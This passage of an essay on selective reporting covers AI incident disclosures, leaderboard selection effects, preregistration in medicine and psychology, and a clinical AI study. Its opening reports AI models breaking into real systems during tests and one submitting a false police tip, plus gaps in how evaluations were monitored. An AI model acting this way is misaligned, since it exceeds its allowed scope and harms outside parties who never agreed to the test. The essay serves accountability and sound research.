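The totals also show how much a rate depends on its denominator. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. By September the count was seven out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second denominator was too large, because the initial scan had flagged only 2% of those transcripts and most of the others probably came from runs in which no such incident could have occurred. The first was too small, because the search had missed some relevant transcripts. A useful rate would count only the runs in which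 the model had access to the internet.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour fits what people intend. In September it said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs and now thought the models were misaligned. A reader who stopped at the first disclosure would have missed both an incident and the changed explanation. The testing partner, Irregular, added little at first. It told Axios, for *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, that its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency".

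The people affected by the false tip took longer to learn of it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model submitted the tip on 18 July, during a test on randomly selected webpages. The Philadelphia police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) covers the police's complaint about the wait.

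Fortune doesn't report when Anthropic discovered the tip, so readers can't tell how long Anthropic failed to notice it and how long it failed to tell anyone during the 81 days. The dates for the first three incidents do separate these delays. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incident, but contacted the affected organisations within three days of finding it. An incident report should always give the dates when the event happened, when the company discovered it, and when the company told the people affected.

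Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the less serious cases into four categories and leaves out the organisations' names. Anthropic said the organisations had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police chose to speak publicly about their own case, so outsiders could compare two accounts of it.

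Outsiders can also check whether Anthropic has kept its promises. In July it promised to release a redacted transcript from one incident within a week, and in September it said it was releasing that transcript. It also announced an initial eight-week agreement with METR, an assessment of a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, and regular reports with clear criteria for what to include. The October report was part of that effort. Outsiders can next look for the METR findings, the separate assessment and the criteria.

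### Why a list of trials isn't enough

If Anthropic had registered every cybersecurity test in advance, with the share of exercises solved as the primary outcome, it could have reported that outcome honestly for every test without mentioning any break-ins, because nobody was measuring them. A registry helps readers find only those missing results that a company had planned to report.

Finding such events requires monitoring. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier monitoring work had largely not covered evaluations. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The post doesn't give the sample size, but small samples are likely to miss rare events. A random review of 1% of runs would have only a 6% chance of including any of the six that Anthropic found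 in July. Reviewing 10% would raise the chance to 47%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

Monitoring helps the public only if the company reports what it finds. As The Next Web points out, legal duties to report incidents begin when the company knows about them, so a company with no duty to monitor can avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. A registry that recorded which tests might have internet access would still help, because investigators would know which transcripts to search and might not overlook a whole set of them.

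Incident counts can also make the companies that search most thoroughly appear less safe. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and reports four incidents may look worse than one that searches none and reports none. A fair comparison requires knowing how many runs each company checked and what it was checking for.

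## Estimating the effect of missing results

An outsider who suspects that results are missing but can't find them can still estimate how much they might matter. Medicine and economics have well-developed methods for this, but most rely on patterns across many similar studies. AI companies haven't published enough comparable field trials of agents for those methods to work, so simpler calculations are more useful for now.

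### Methods that need many studies

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its estimated effect on one axis and its precision on the other. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. If small studies with poor results are missing, one corner of the funnel is empty. A common rule of thumb is to collect at least ten studies before testing for this. Even then, the plot can miss a serious problem, as it did with the antidepressant trials. It can also raise a false alarm if small pilots really do go better than large ones, which might happen because a company's engineers give them more attention.

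A p-curve uses only statistically significant results. If an agent has no effect, about a fifth of the p-values below 0.05 will also be below 0.01. If it has a real effect, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting it, nearly three-quarters will be below 0.01. *P-Curve*, by Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, argues that only real effects should produce this surplus of very low values, so a reader can check whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of results. However, *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool* warns that null effects can produce the same pattern under some conditions. *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026), published on Replication Index, a site that promotes a rival method, points out that a p-curve doesn't test whether publication bias exists. A p-curve also can't estimate how many trials are missing.

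Selection models estimate how much more likely some results are to be published than others. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) describes two ways to do this. One compares published experiments with later repeats. Without selection, the original and the repeat would be equally likely to show the larger effect. The other compares precise studies with imprecise ones. Without selection, the imprecise studies' results should follow the same distribution as the precise ones', but with more scatter. Using repeated experiments in economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, findings of significant job losses were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant findings.

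These models estimate only the relative odds that different results are published. A company that publishes all its successes and a tenth of its failures leaves the same pattern as one that publishes half its successes and a twentieth of its failures, so the model can't show how many trials were run. Comparing precise and imprecise studies also requires that a study's precision is unrelated to the true effect, which would be false if a company gave its most promising agents the longest trials. DellaVigna and Linos could use a selection model on nudges because they had dozens of similar trials, whereas an AI company may have three shops, each with a different model, tools and customers.

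### Picking the best of several

Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of an agent and publishes the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the truth. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the published score will exceed the truth by about 15 points on average, even though the company measured every version honestly.

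If the versions differ in quality, the winner is probably both better and luckier than the rest. The last column of this table assumes that the versions' true quality varies as much as the measurement error does.

| Versions tried | Average overstatement if all are equally good | Average overstatement if true quality also varies by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points | 8.2 points |
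| 10 | 15.4 points | 10.9 points |
| 20 | 18.7 points | 13.2 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points | 15.9 points |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions tested, so a rough guess at that number is often good enough. The size of the standard error matters more. If an agent's true success rate is 80% and the company tests each version on 100 separate tasks, the standard error is 4 points, and the best of ten versions will score about 86%. With 10,000 tasks per version, the overstatement would be about half a point. In a field trial, the standard error should also include variation between weeks and sites, which a calculation based only on the number of tasks leaves out.

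The same thing happens when many companies compete on one benchmark. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they estimated that the two leaders' shared score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. An outsider could make the same estimate for a field trial only with the results of every version on every task.

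When the number of versions is secret, a reader can apply the usual correction for multiple tests in reverse, calculating how many hidden attempts it would take to explain the result by luck. If an agent has no real advantage, five independent attempts have about a 5% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower. For a p-value of 0.001 or lower, it takes 51 attempts to reach the same chance. A reader who suspects that the company made 20 attempts should therefore doubt a p-value of 0.01 more than one of 0.001.

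Versions of the same agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so they provide fewer chances for a lucky result than the same number of unrelated agents would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions could require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they were. They also checked 394 claims that one model beat the next-ranked model on a public leaderboard. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even before correcting for selection, so hidden versions may not be the main problem.

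### The Leaderboard Illusion

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which shows users answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores that adjust for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper disclosed this.

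The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much scores could differ by chance. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The team also simulated the benefit of private testing, but the paper reports two different results. Its summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions.

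Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it, subject to capacity. It said the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated that private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation did not distinguish between finding a better version and finding one that scored well by luck.

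Arena was right that the 17-point gap between the copies was ordinary noise, but a company that publishes its highest score benefits from such noise. The copies' margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a company independently tested 27 equally good versions with that precision, the highest score would be about 21 points too high.

Arena's objection to the simulation also has some merit. For the best of 20 versions to gain 50 points, their scores must have had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If noise alone had a standard deviation of 11 points, luck would account for only about 8 of the 50 points, and the other 42 would come from finding a version that voters really preferred. Arena considers such a search a proper use of a benchmark, which is reasonable if the company then releases the winning version. However, in an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison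 (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to voters. Singh's team couldn't see the private versions' scores, so outsiders can't calculate how much Meta gained from luck.

Arena has since dealt with part of the problem. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing, until enough people had voted after the release. The luck that helped a version get chosen doesn't carry over to the new votes. But under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as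 three at a time. The policy includes neither rule, so readers still don't know how many versions a company tried.

Companies can benefit from luck without any private testing. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, showed that openly submitting copies of one model can improve a company's best rank, because each copy gets its own set of votes. They proposed asking each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest of their scores, which removes nearly all the benefit of submitting copies.

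### Worst-case bounds

A reader who knows how many trials took place but has seen only some of the results can use a different calculation to find the lowest and highest possible average. Suppose a company ran eight pilots and published three, with an average success rate of 80%. Those three rates add up to 240 points. If the other five pilots all scored 0%, the average over all eight is 240 ÷ 8, or 30%. If they all scored 100%, it is 740 ÷ 8, or 92.5%. The true average must lie within this range, whatever the company's reasons for leaving out the other five.

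The range is wide because most of the pilots are missing, and only more information or assumptions can narrow it. If a reader assumes that the unpublished pilots did no better on average than the published ones, the upper limit falls to 80%. The reader can also work out what would overturn a particular claim. For example, the overall average would be below 50% only if the five missing pilots averaged less than 32%. Someone who knows the business may be able to judge how likely that is.

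These figures count every pilot equally, but a buyer may want to know the success rate over all tasks. If the three published pilots handled 900 of the company's 1,000 tasks and succeeded on 80% of them, the overall rate must be between 72% and 82%. Profit is harder to bound because it has no natural minimum or maximum. The reader has to assume limits, such as that no shop could lose more than its budget.

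The method also requires the correct number of trials. If the company had actually run 20 pilots, the range would be 12% to 97%. The published results must be right too. A reader who had only the journal articles on antidepressants and the total number of trials would have put the share of positive trials between 65% and 96%. The FDA's figure of 51% is outside that range because some articles had presented unfavourable trials as successes.

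### When a review finds nothing

Companies often report that reviewers found no harmful acts. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for interpreting such a result. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. For 500 agent runs with no harmful act, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. At that rate, 500 runs would still contain no harmful act about 5% of the time, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

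A rate of 0.6% would mean 600 harmful acts in 100,000 runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 runs without a harmful act.

The limit is valid only if the reviewed runs are representative of the runs the reader cares about. Five hundred conversations with polite customers are weak evidence of how an agent treats someone trying to cheat it. The runs should also be independent. If they all came from ten customers, they may provide little more evidence than ten runs would. If the reviewers miss half of all harmful acts, the limit doubles to 1.2%.

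Selective reporting can make a trial's result meaningless. If an agent does something harmful in 0.2% of runs, a batch of 500 runs has about a 37% chance of containing no harmful acts. A company that reviewed ten such batches could expect three or four to be clean, and it could truthfully report any one of those as "no harmful acts in 500 runs".

### What an estimate can justify

All these calculations depend on assumptions or outside information, such as the number of versions or pilots. They can show how much missing results would matter, but can't prove that a company left any out. Suppose a company reports that its booking agent handled 86 of 100 appointments correctly, and a former employee mentions ten versions. If the versions were equally good, and the company tested each on 100 separate appointments and reported the best result, the true rate is probably closer to 80%. If nine of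 the versions were drafts that were never tested with patients, 86% needs no correction for selection. A reader can fairly report both figures, each with a margin of error, but can't conclude that the company hid nine worse results.

The reader can then ask how many versions the company tested and how the one it chose performed on appointments handled after that choice. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask for a similar count, along with a record of how the company chose its candidates before it saw any benchmark results. They also state that they make no claim about whether any company tested models in secret. If a company won't give the number, the reader should keep the wider range and mention that the company declined to answer.

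## How well preregistration has worked in other fields

Outsiders would have to estimate much less if companies recorded their trials, outcomes and analyses in advance. Medicine has had a large public registry for such records since 2000, and psychology and economics widely adopted the idea in the 2010s. The results are mixed, partly because people use "preregistration" for practices that prevent quite different problems.

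### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to list a trial publicly before it begins. A listing shows that the trial exists and, in most medical registries, includes its main outcomes and expected end date. An analysis plan adds the statistical details, and a good one also specifies when the trial will stop.

A registered report adds outside review before the results exist. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the standard format, which the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013 and over 300 journals have since adopted. The journal's promise to publish holds only if the authors follow the approved plan. They can add exploratory analyses later, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's permission.

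A separate rule, the duty to post results, requires whoever ran the trial to publish the main findings by a deadline, usually in a registry, even if no journal will accept them.

This table shows how far each remedy limits the seven decisions where selection can enter, assuming that people obey the rules.

| Decision | Public listing | Analysis plan | Registered report | Duty to post results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
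| Which trials to start | No | No | No | No |
| Which trials to stop | Reveals an early end | Yes, with a stopping rule | Yes, with a stopping rule | No |
| Which trials to publish | Reveals a missing trial | No | Mostly, though authors can withdraw | Yes |
| Which outcomes to report | Reveals a missing outcome, if listed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if listed |
| Which analysis to use | No | Yes | Yes | No |
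| Which finding to headline | No | Partly | Partly, because reviewers check the wording | Partly, because readers can check the figures |
| When to publish | No | No | No | Yes |

No remedy affects which trials start, so even if Opower had registered its first ten energy-saving trials perfectly, it could still have overstated how much energy its letters would save elsewhere.

Listing a trial makes a missing result visible but doesn't make anyone publish it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials that British universities had listed on the main US registry. In October 2020, 1,468 of these trials had been finished for more than 13 months but had no results on the registry. They made up about 90% of the trials whose results were due, though US law required results for only four of them. Results from some of the others may have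 appeared in journals.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

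Kaplan and Irvin checked several other possible causes of the drop. Comparing treatments with other drugs instead of a placebo would have been a harder test, but 64% of the later trials used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Companies still contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would normally make favourable results more likely.

Kaplan and Irvin's search found ten trials with no published results, and researchers may have hidden more failures before 2000 than after. Even if all ten were early failures, the early success rate would fall only from 57% to 43% (17 of 40), still far above the later rate of 8%.

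The outcomes also changed, but this wasn't the main reason fewer trials found a benefit either. Many early trials measured blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing illness. But a rough sort of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list shows a drop even among those whose primary outcome was illness or death. About seven of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

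Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they can't show registration caused the change.

They also counted a trial as registered if its entry came before its publication, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000. Registration can't have shaped the original design of those 18 trials, though it could have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the end.

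The most persuasive evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Assuming those 12 don't include either of the two successful trials, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success if their researchers had been free to choose the headline result afterwards. That is almost exactly the success rate before 2000. This doesn't prove that earlier researchers switched outcomes, but it shows how much switching could have raised their success rate.

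### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Psychologists may use registered reports for different kinds of question than ordinary papers. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 repeated an earlier experiment, and researchers often repeat experiments whose results they doubt. But even among the 30 that tested something new, only half had positive results. Better hypotheses can't easily explain why 96% of the ordinary papers had positive results. Psychologists commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so about a fifth of the tests should have come out negative even if every hypothesis had been true, and many studies fall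 short of 80%.

Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, is an unusually good test of preregistration because the true effects are presumably all zero. *Registered reports* covers a journal in the field that published both ordinary papers and registered reports. In the 35 ordinary papers, 28.4% of 232 tests were significant. In the 25 registered reports, 8.4% of 131 tests were significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 16.8%. Chance alone should produce about 5%, which fits the registered reports but not the ordinary papers. Neither the topic nor the date of publication explained the difference.

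Preregistration seems to do much less when nobody reviews the plan in advance. Psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies that had won prizes or badges with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but not significantly so. The comparison was imperfect because it counted planned hypotheses in the preregistered studies and nearly every reported result in the others. Journals could also reject studies in either group for disappointing results, which they can't do once they have accepted a registered report.

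The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of how many participants they needed. Planning ahead may have improved the studies even if it didn't stop selective reporting. Alternatively, careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

Soderberg, Errington and colleagues tried to deal with that last problem when they compared the quality of registered reports and ordinary papers. Their study, summarised in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), matched 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. About half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals at around the same time.

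The team recruited 353 researchers to each review one paper of each kind, in random order. They rated the question and methods before seeing the results. Registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. The differences were large for overall quality and for the rigour of the methods and analysis, but those for novelty were small enough to be due to chance.

Matching authors makes it less likely that registered reports look better only because better researchers write them, but the same researchers may still save their most careful projects for the format. The Center for Open Science promotes registered reports, so a test by sceptics would be useful. Some of the improvement probably comes from the review itself, because reviewers who see a plan can fix a bad design before the study is run. A team that writes a plan and shows it to nobody would miss that benefit.

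*Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, though on balance they still recommended it.

### Vague plans and ignored plans

Economists have tested whether preregistration reduces p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05. If nobody p-hacked, p-values just below 0.05 should be about as common as p-values just above it. A surplus just below 0.05 suggests either that researchers p-hacked or that journals rejected results that narrowly missed significance.

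Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Preregistered trials as a whole did not differ meaningfully from the others, but those with a complete analysis plan had significantly fewer signs of p-hacking.

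This is probably because a short registry entry leaves too many choices open. A researcher who registers only that the study will measure "the effect on household income" can still count income monthly or yearly, include or exclude gifts, and drop the richest households. A detailed plan settles those choices in advance. But researchers who write detailed plans may also be more scrupulous in general, so the plans may explain only part of the difference.

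Even a detailed plan has little effect if researchers can depart from it without telling anyone. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science*, all in papers that carried a preregistration badge. Only two studies had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every change and nine disclosed none. The changes mostly concerned sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analyses.

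Many of those changes may have been sensible. A researcher who planned to recruit 200 people and found 187 has done nothing wrong. But readers could see from the badge that a plan existed, and most would have assumed that the researchers had kept to it. The COMPare team checked leading medical journals and found the same practice of changing outcomes without saying so.

Experts can make this mistake even in a paper about good practice. *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable*, which Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, was retracted in 2024. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and tried to replicate one another's findings. The paper reported a high replication rate and credited it to large samples, open methods and preregistration. Some of the best-known advocates of preregistration co-wrote it,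 including Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science.

Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, compared the paper with the project's registered documents. The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but the documents did not include the analyses that supported its main claim. The project originally focused on whether effects shrink when scientists test them repeatedly.

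The journal's editors upheld the criticism and also concluded that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. All the authors agreed to the retraction because the statement about preregistration was wrong, but they disputed the editors' other concerns.

The retraction shows that a claim of preregistration needs checking even when the authors know the subject as well as anyone. The journal's reviewers missed the error before publication, and the critics could catch it because they were able to compare the registered documents with the paper. The retraction doesn't show that the 16 effects were false, or that preregistration fails to make findings more reliable.

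### The US law on posting results

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 created a legal duty to report. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives the deadlines. Whoever is responsible for a trial must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the primary outcome.

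The law doesn't cover most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. For example, it leaves out the earliest drug trials, small feasibility studies of medical devices, and trials of ways to change people's behaviour.

Many clinical trials that are legally required to report their results do not do so on time. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported within the year allowed, 23% had reported late, and 36% had not reported at all. Compliance was not improving, and DeVito and his co-authors thought weak enforcement was the likely cause.

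More recent figures are somewhat better. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of trials that very probably fell under the law had posted no results. The campaign group TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) reports 21.5%, based on an independent tracking tool. Both figures are below DeVito's 36%, but the three counts may cover different sets of trials, so they are weak evidence of progress.

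The gap between 29.6% and 21.5% results from how the law is written. FDA staff have to go through a trial's files to decide whether the duty applies to it, which TranspariMED considers a major obstacle to enforcement. A rule that made it obvious which trials were covered would be easier to enforce, and outsiders could calculate the denominator themselves.

The FDA can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026), but it starts with a private warning called a pre-notice. Between 2013 and April 2026, it sent 232 pre-notices and followed up with only eight formal notices, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. TranspariMED reports that the agency has never imposed a fine. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency refused but agreed to publish its pre-notices, according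 to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

The few formal notices may have worked quite well. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows a response letter for six of the eight cases, dated about three to ten months after the notice. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the agency's warnings have some effect and that the problem is how rarely it acts.

In March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, expected the messages to get hundreds of missing results published. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition for fines, worried that they would be more symbolic than substantive. The FDA also sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance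 letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The European Medicines Agency relies on automatic reminders before, on and after each reporting deadline. By the agency's own count, under 10% of trials due to report results in Europe had not done so (Bruckner 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). The agency now publishes that share every quarter. Bruckner points out that it could have chosen an easier measure, such as the number of results posted, which would rise each year even if compliance fell.

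The European figure calls for some caution. An academic study discussed in May 2026 found that half of drug trials in Europe were breaking the new transparency law, but an independent dashboard gives a different compliance rate. Late results and deadline extensions could account for some of the difference. Regulators don't seem to check whether the posted documents contain everything the law requires, and earlier research found that some lacked basic outcome data.

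### When registration worked

Registration has worked best when the plan was specific, somebody compared it with the report, and the researchers stood to lose something by not reporting.

An outsider can check whether researchers followed their plan if it specifies an outcome, a date and a method of analysis. Almost any report would match a plan to study only "performance". This difference probably explains why Brodeur's team found a benefit from complete plans but not from registration alone.

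Somebody has to compare the paper with its preregistered plan, and readers seldom will. Reviewers do this as part of their job for a registered report, but usually nobody is responsible for it with an ordinary preregistration. That is how 24 of the 27 studies in *Psychological Science* could be published with at least one undisclosed change.

Posting results in a registry gives readers a second account of the same trial. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) looked at late-stage drug and device trials published in high-impact journals. In 74% of them, at least one detail differed between the registry and the article. Some of these discrepancies were probably trivial, but nobody would have noticed any of them without the registry.

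The consequences of not reporting vary. An author who abandons a registered report loses a guaranteed publication. A university that ignores the US law has so far risked very little, but a company seeking approval for a drug risks more because it needs a favourable decision from the agency that enforces that law.

Reporting has improved a lot for trials behind newly approved drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before the 2007 law with trials that the law covered. The registry had results for 10% of the 101 earlier trials and for all 41 of the covered ones. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, ten were never published and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. All six covered trials without a positive result were published, one of them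 with a misleading interpretation.

Six is too few to rule out luck. At the old rate of non-publication, there would still have been about an 8% chance of all six being published. The rise in posted results is too large to be luck, but it applies only to drugs that won approval. A company that gives up on a drug has no application to protect, and its failed trials are the most likely to go unreported.

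## Recent AI trials with and without registration

In 2025 researchers studied an AI tool twice in the same chain of Kenyan clinics, once in a registered trial and once, apparently, without a public plan. The two studies show what registration can add to a company's own account of its product, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of registration.

AI Consult advises clinicians at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and built the tool into its electronic medical records. When a clinician finishes part of a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks the entry in the background. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up shows a serious warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician then decides what to do. AI Consult is not an AI agent, because it can't prescribe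 drugs or order tests itself, but reporting a trial of such a tool fairly involves most of the same choices as reporting a trial of an agent.

### The study with OpenAI

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and employed seven of the 18 authors.

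Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. All four were primary outcomes and remained statistically significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

These figures leave out the first month, which Penda treated as an induction period. Clinicians had some initial training and used the tool with real patients while Penda fixed faults such as slow responses and requests for tests that the clinics didn't offer. Clinicians often ignored the red warnings, and at first 35% to 40% of visits ended with one unresolved. The rate was similar in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing its warnings to anyone.

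From 1 March, Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. Colleagues coached them, managers praised those who used it well, and Penda told each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

| Type of error | Reduction in the induction month (95% interval) | Reduction in the main period (95% interval) |
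|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choosing tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Excluding the first month makes sense because a clinic considering the tool wants to know how well it works once staff are used to it. But the exclusion also made the two best-known results look better. If the graded visits were split between the two periods in the same proportion as all visits, including the first month would reduce the improvement to about 12% for diagnosis and 9% for treatment. Both results would probably still be significant.

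Korom and colleagues take the stronger results in the main period as evidence that the push for adoption worked. It may have, but by then Penda had also improved the tool and the clinicians had more practice. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives p-values of about 0.2 for the change in diagnosis between periods and 0.07 for the change in treatment, so chance could explain either change.

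Readers can make these calculations because the team published the results for both periods, but they can't tell when the team decided which period would count. The main text of the paper gives an ethics approval number and a link to the analysis code, but mentions no trial registration or advance analysis plan. The code shows how the team reached its final figures, but not which decisions the team made before seeing the data. The ethics committee's files may contain an earlier plan, since Chan's team found the protocols for the Danish trials in files of this kind.

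OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) announced the results under the line "Study of 40,000 patient visits finds clinicians using AI copilot made fewer errors". That number is misleading, because doctors graded only 5,666 of the visits, and the main results come from roughly 3,400 of those. OpenAI's exact total of 39,849 visits is also slightly wrong, since the paper's figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI probably swapped two digits in the count for the AI group, giving 20,859 visits where the paper's table has 20,589. The mistake doesn't affect the findings.

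The announcement did include the less impressive results for patients. When Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI also mentioned that a randomised trial of patient outcomes was under way. But it left out one drawback reported in the paper. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it.

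### The registered trial

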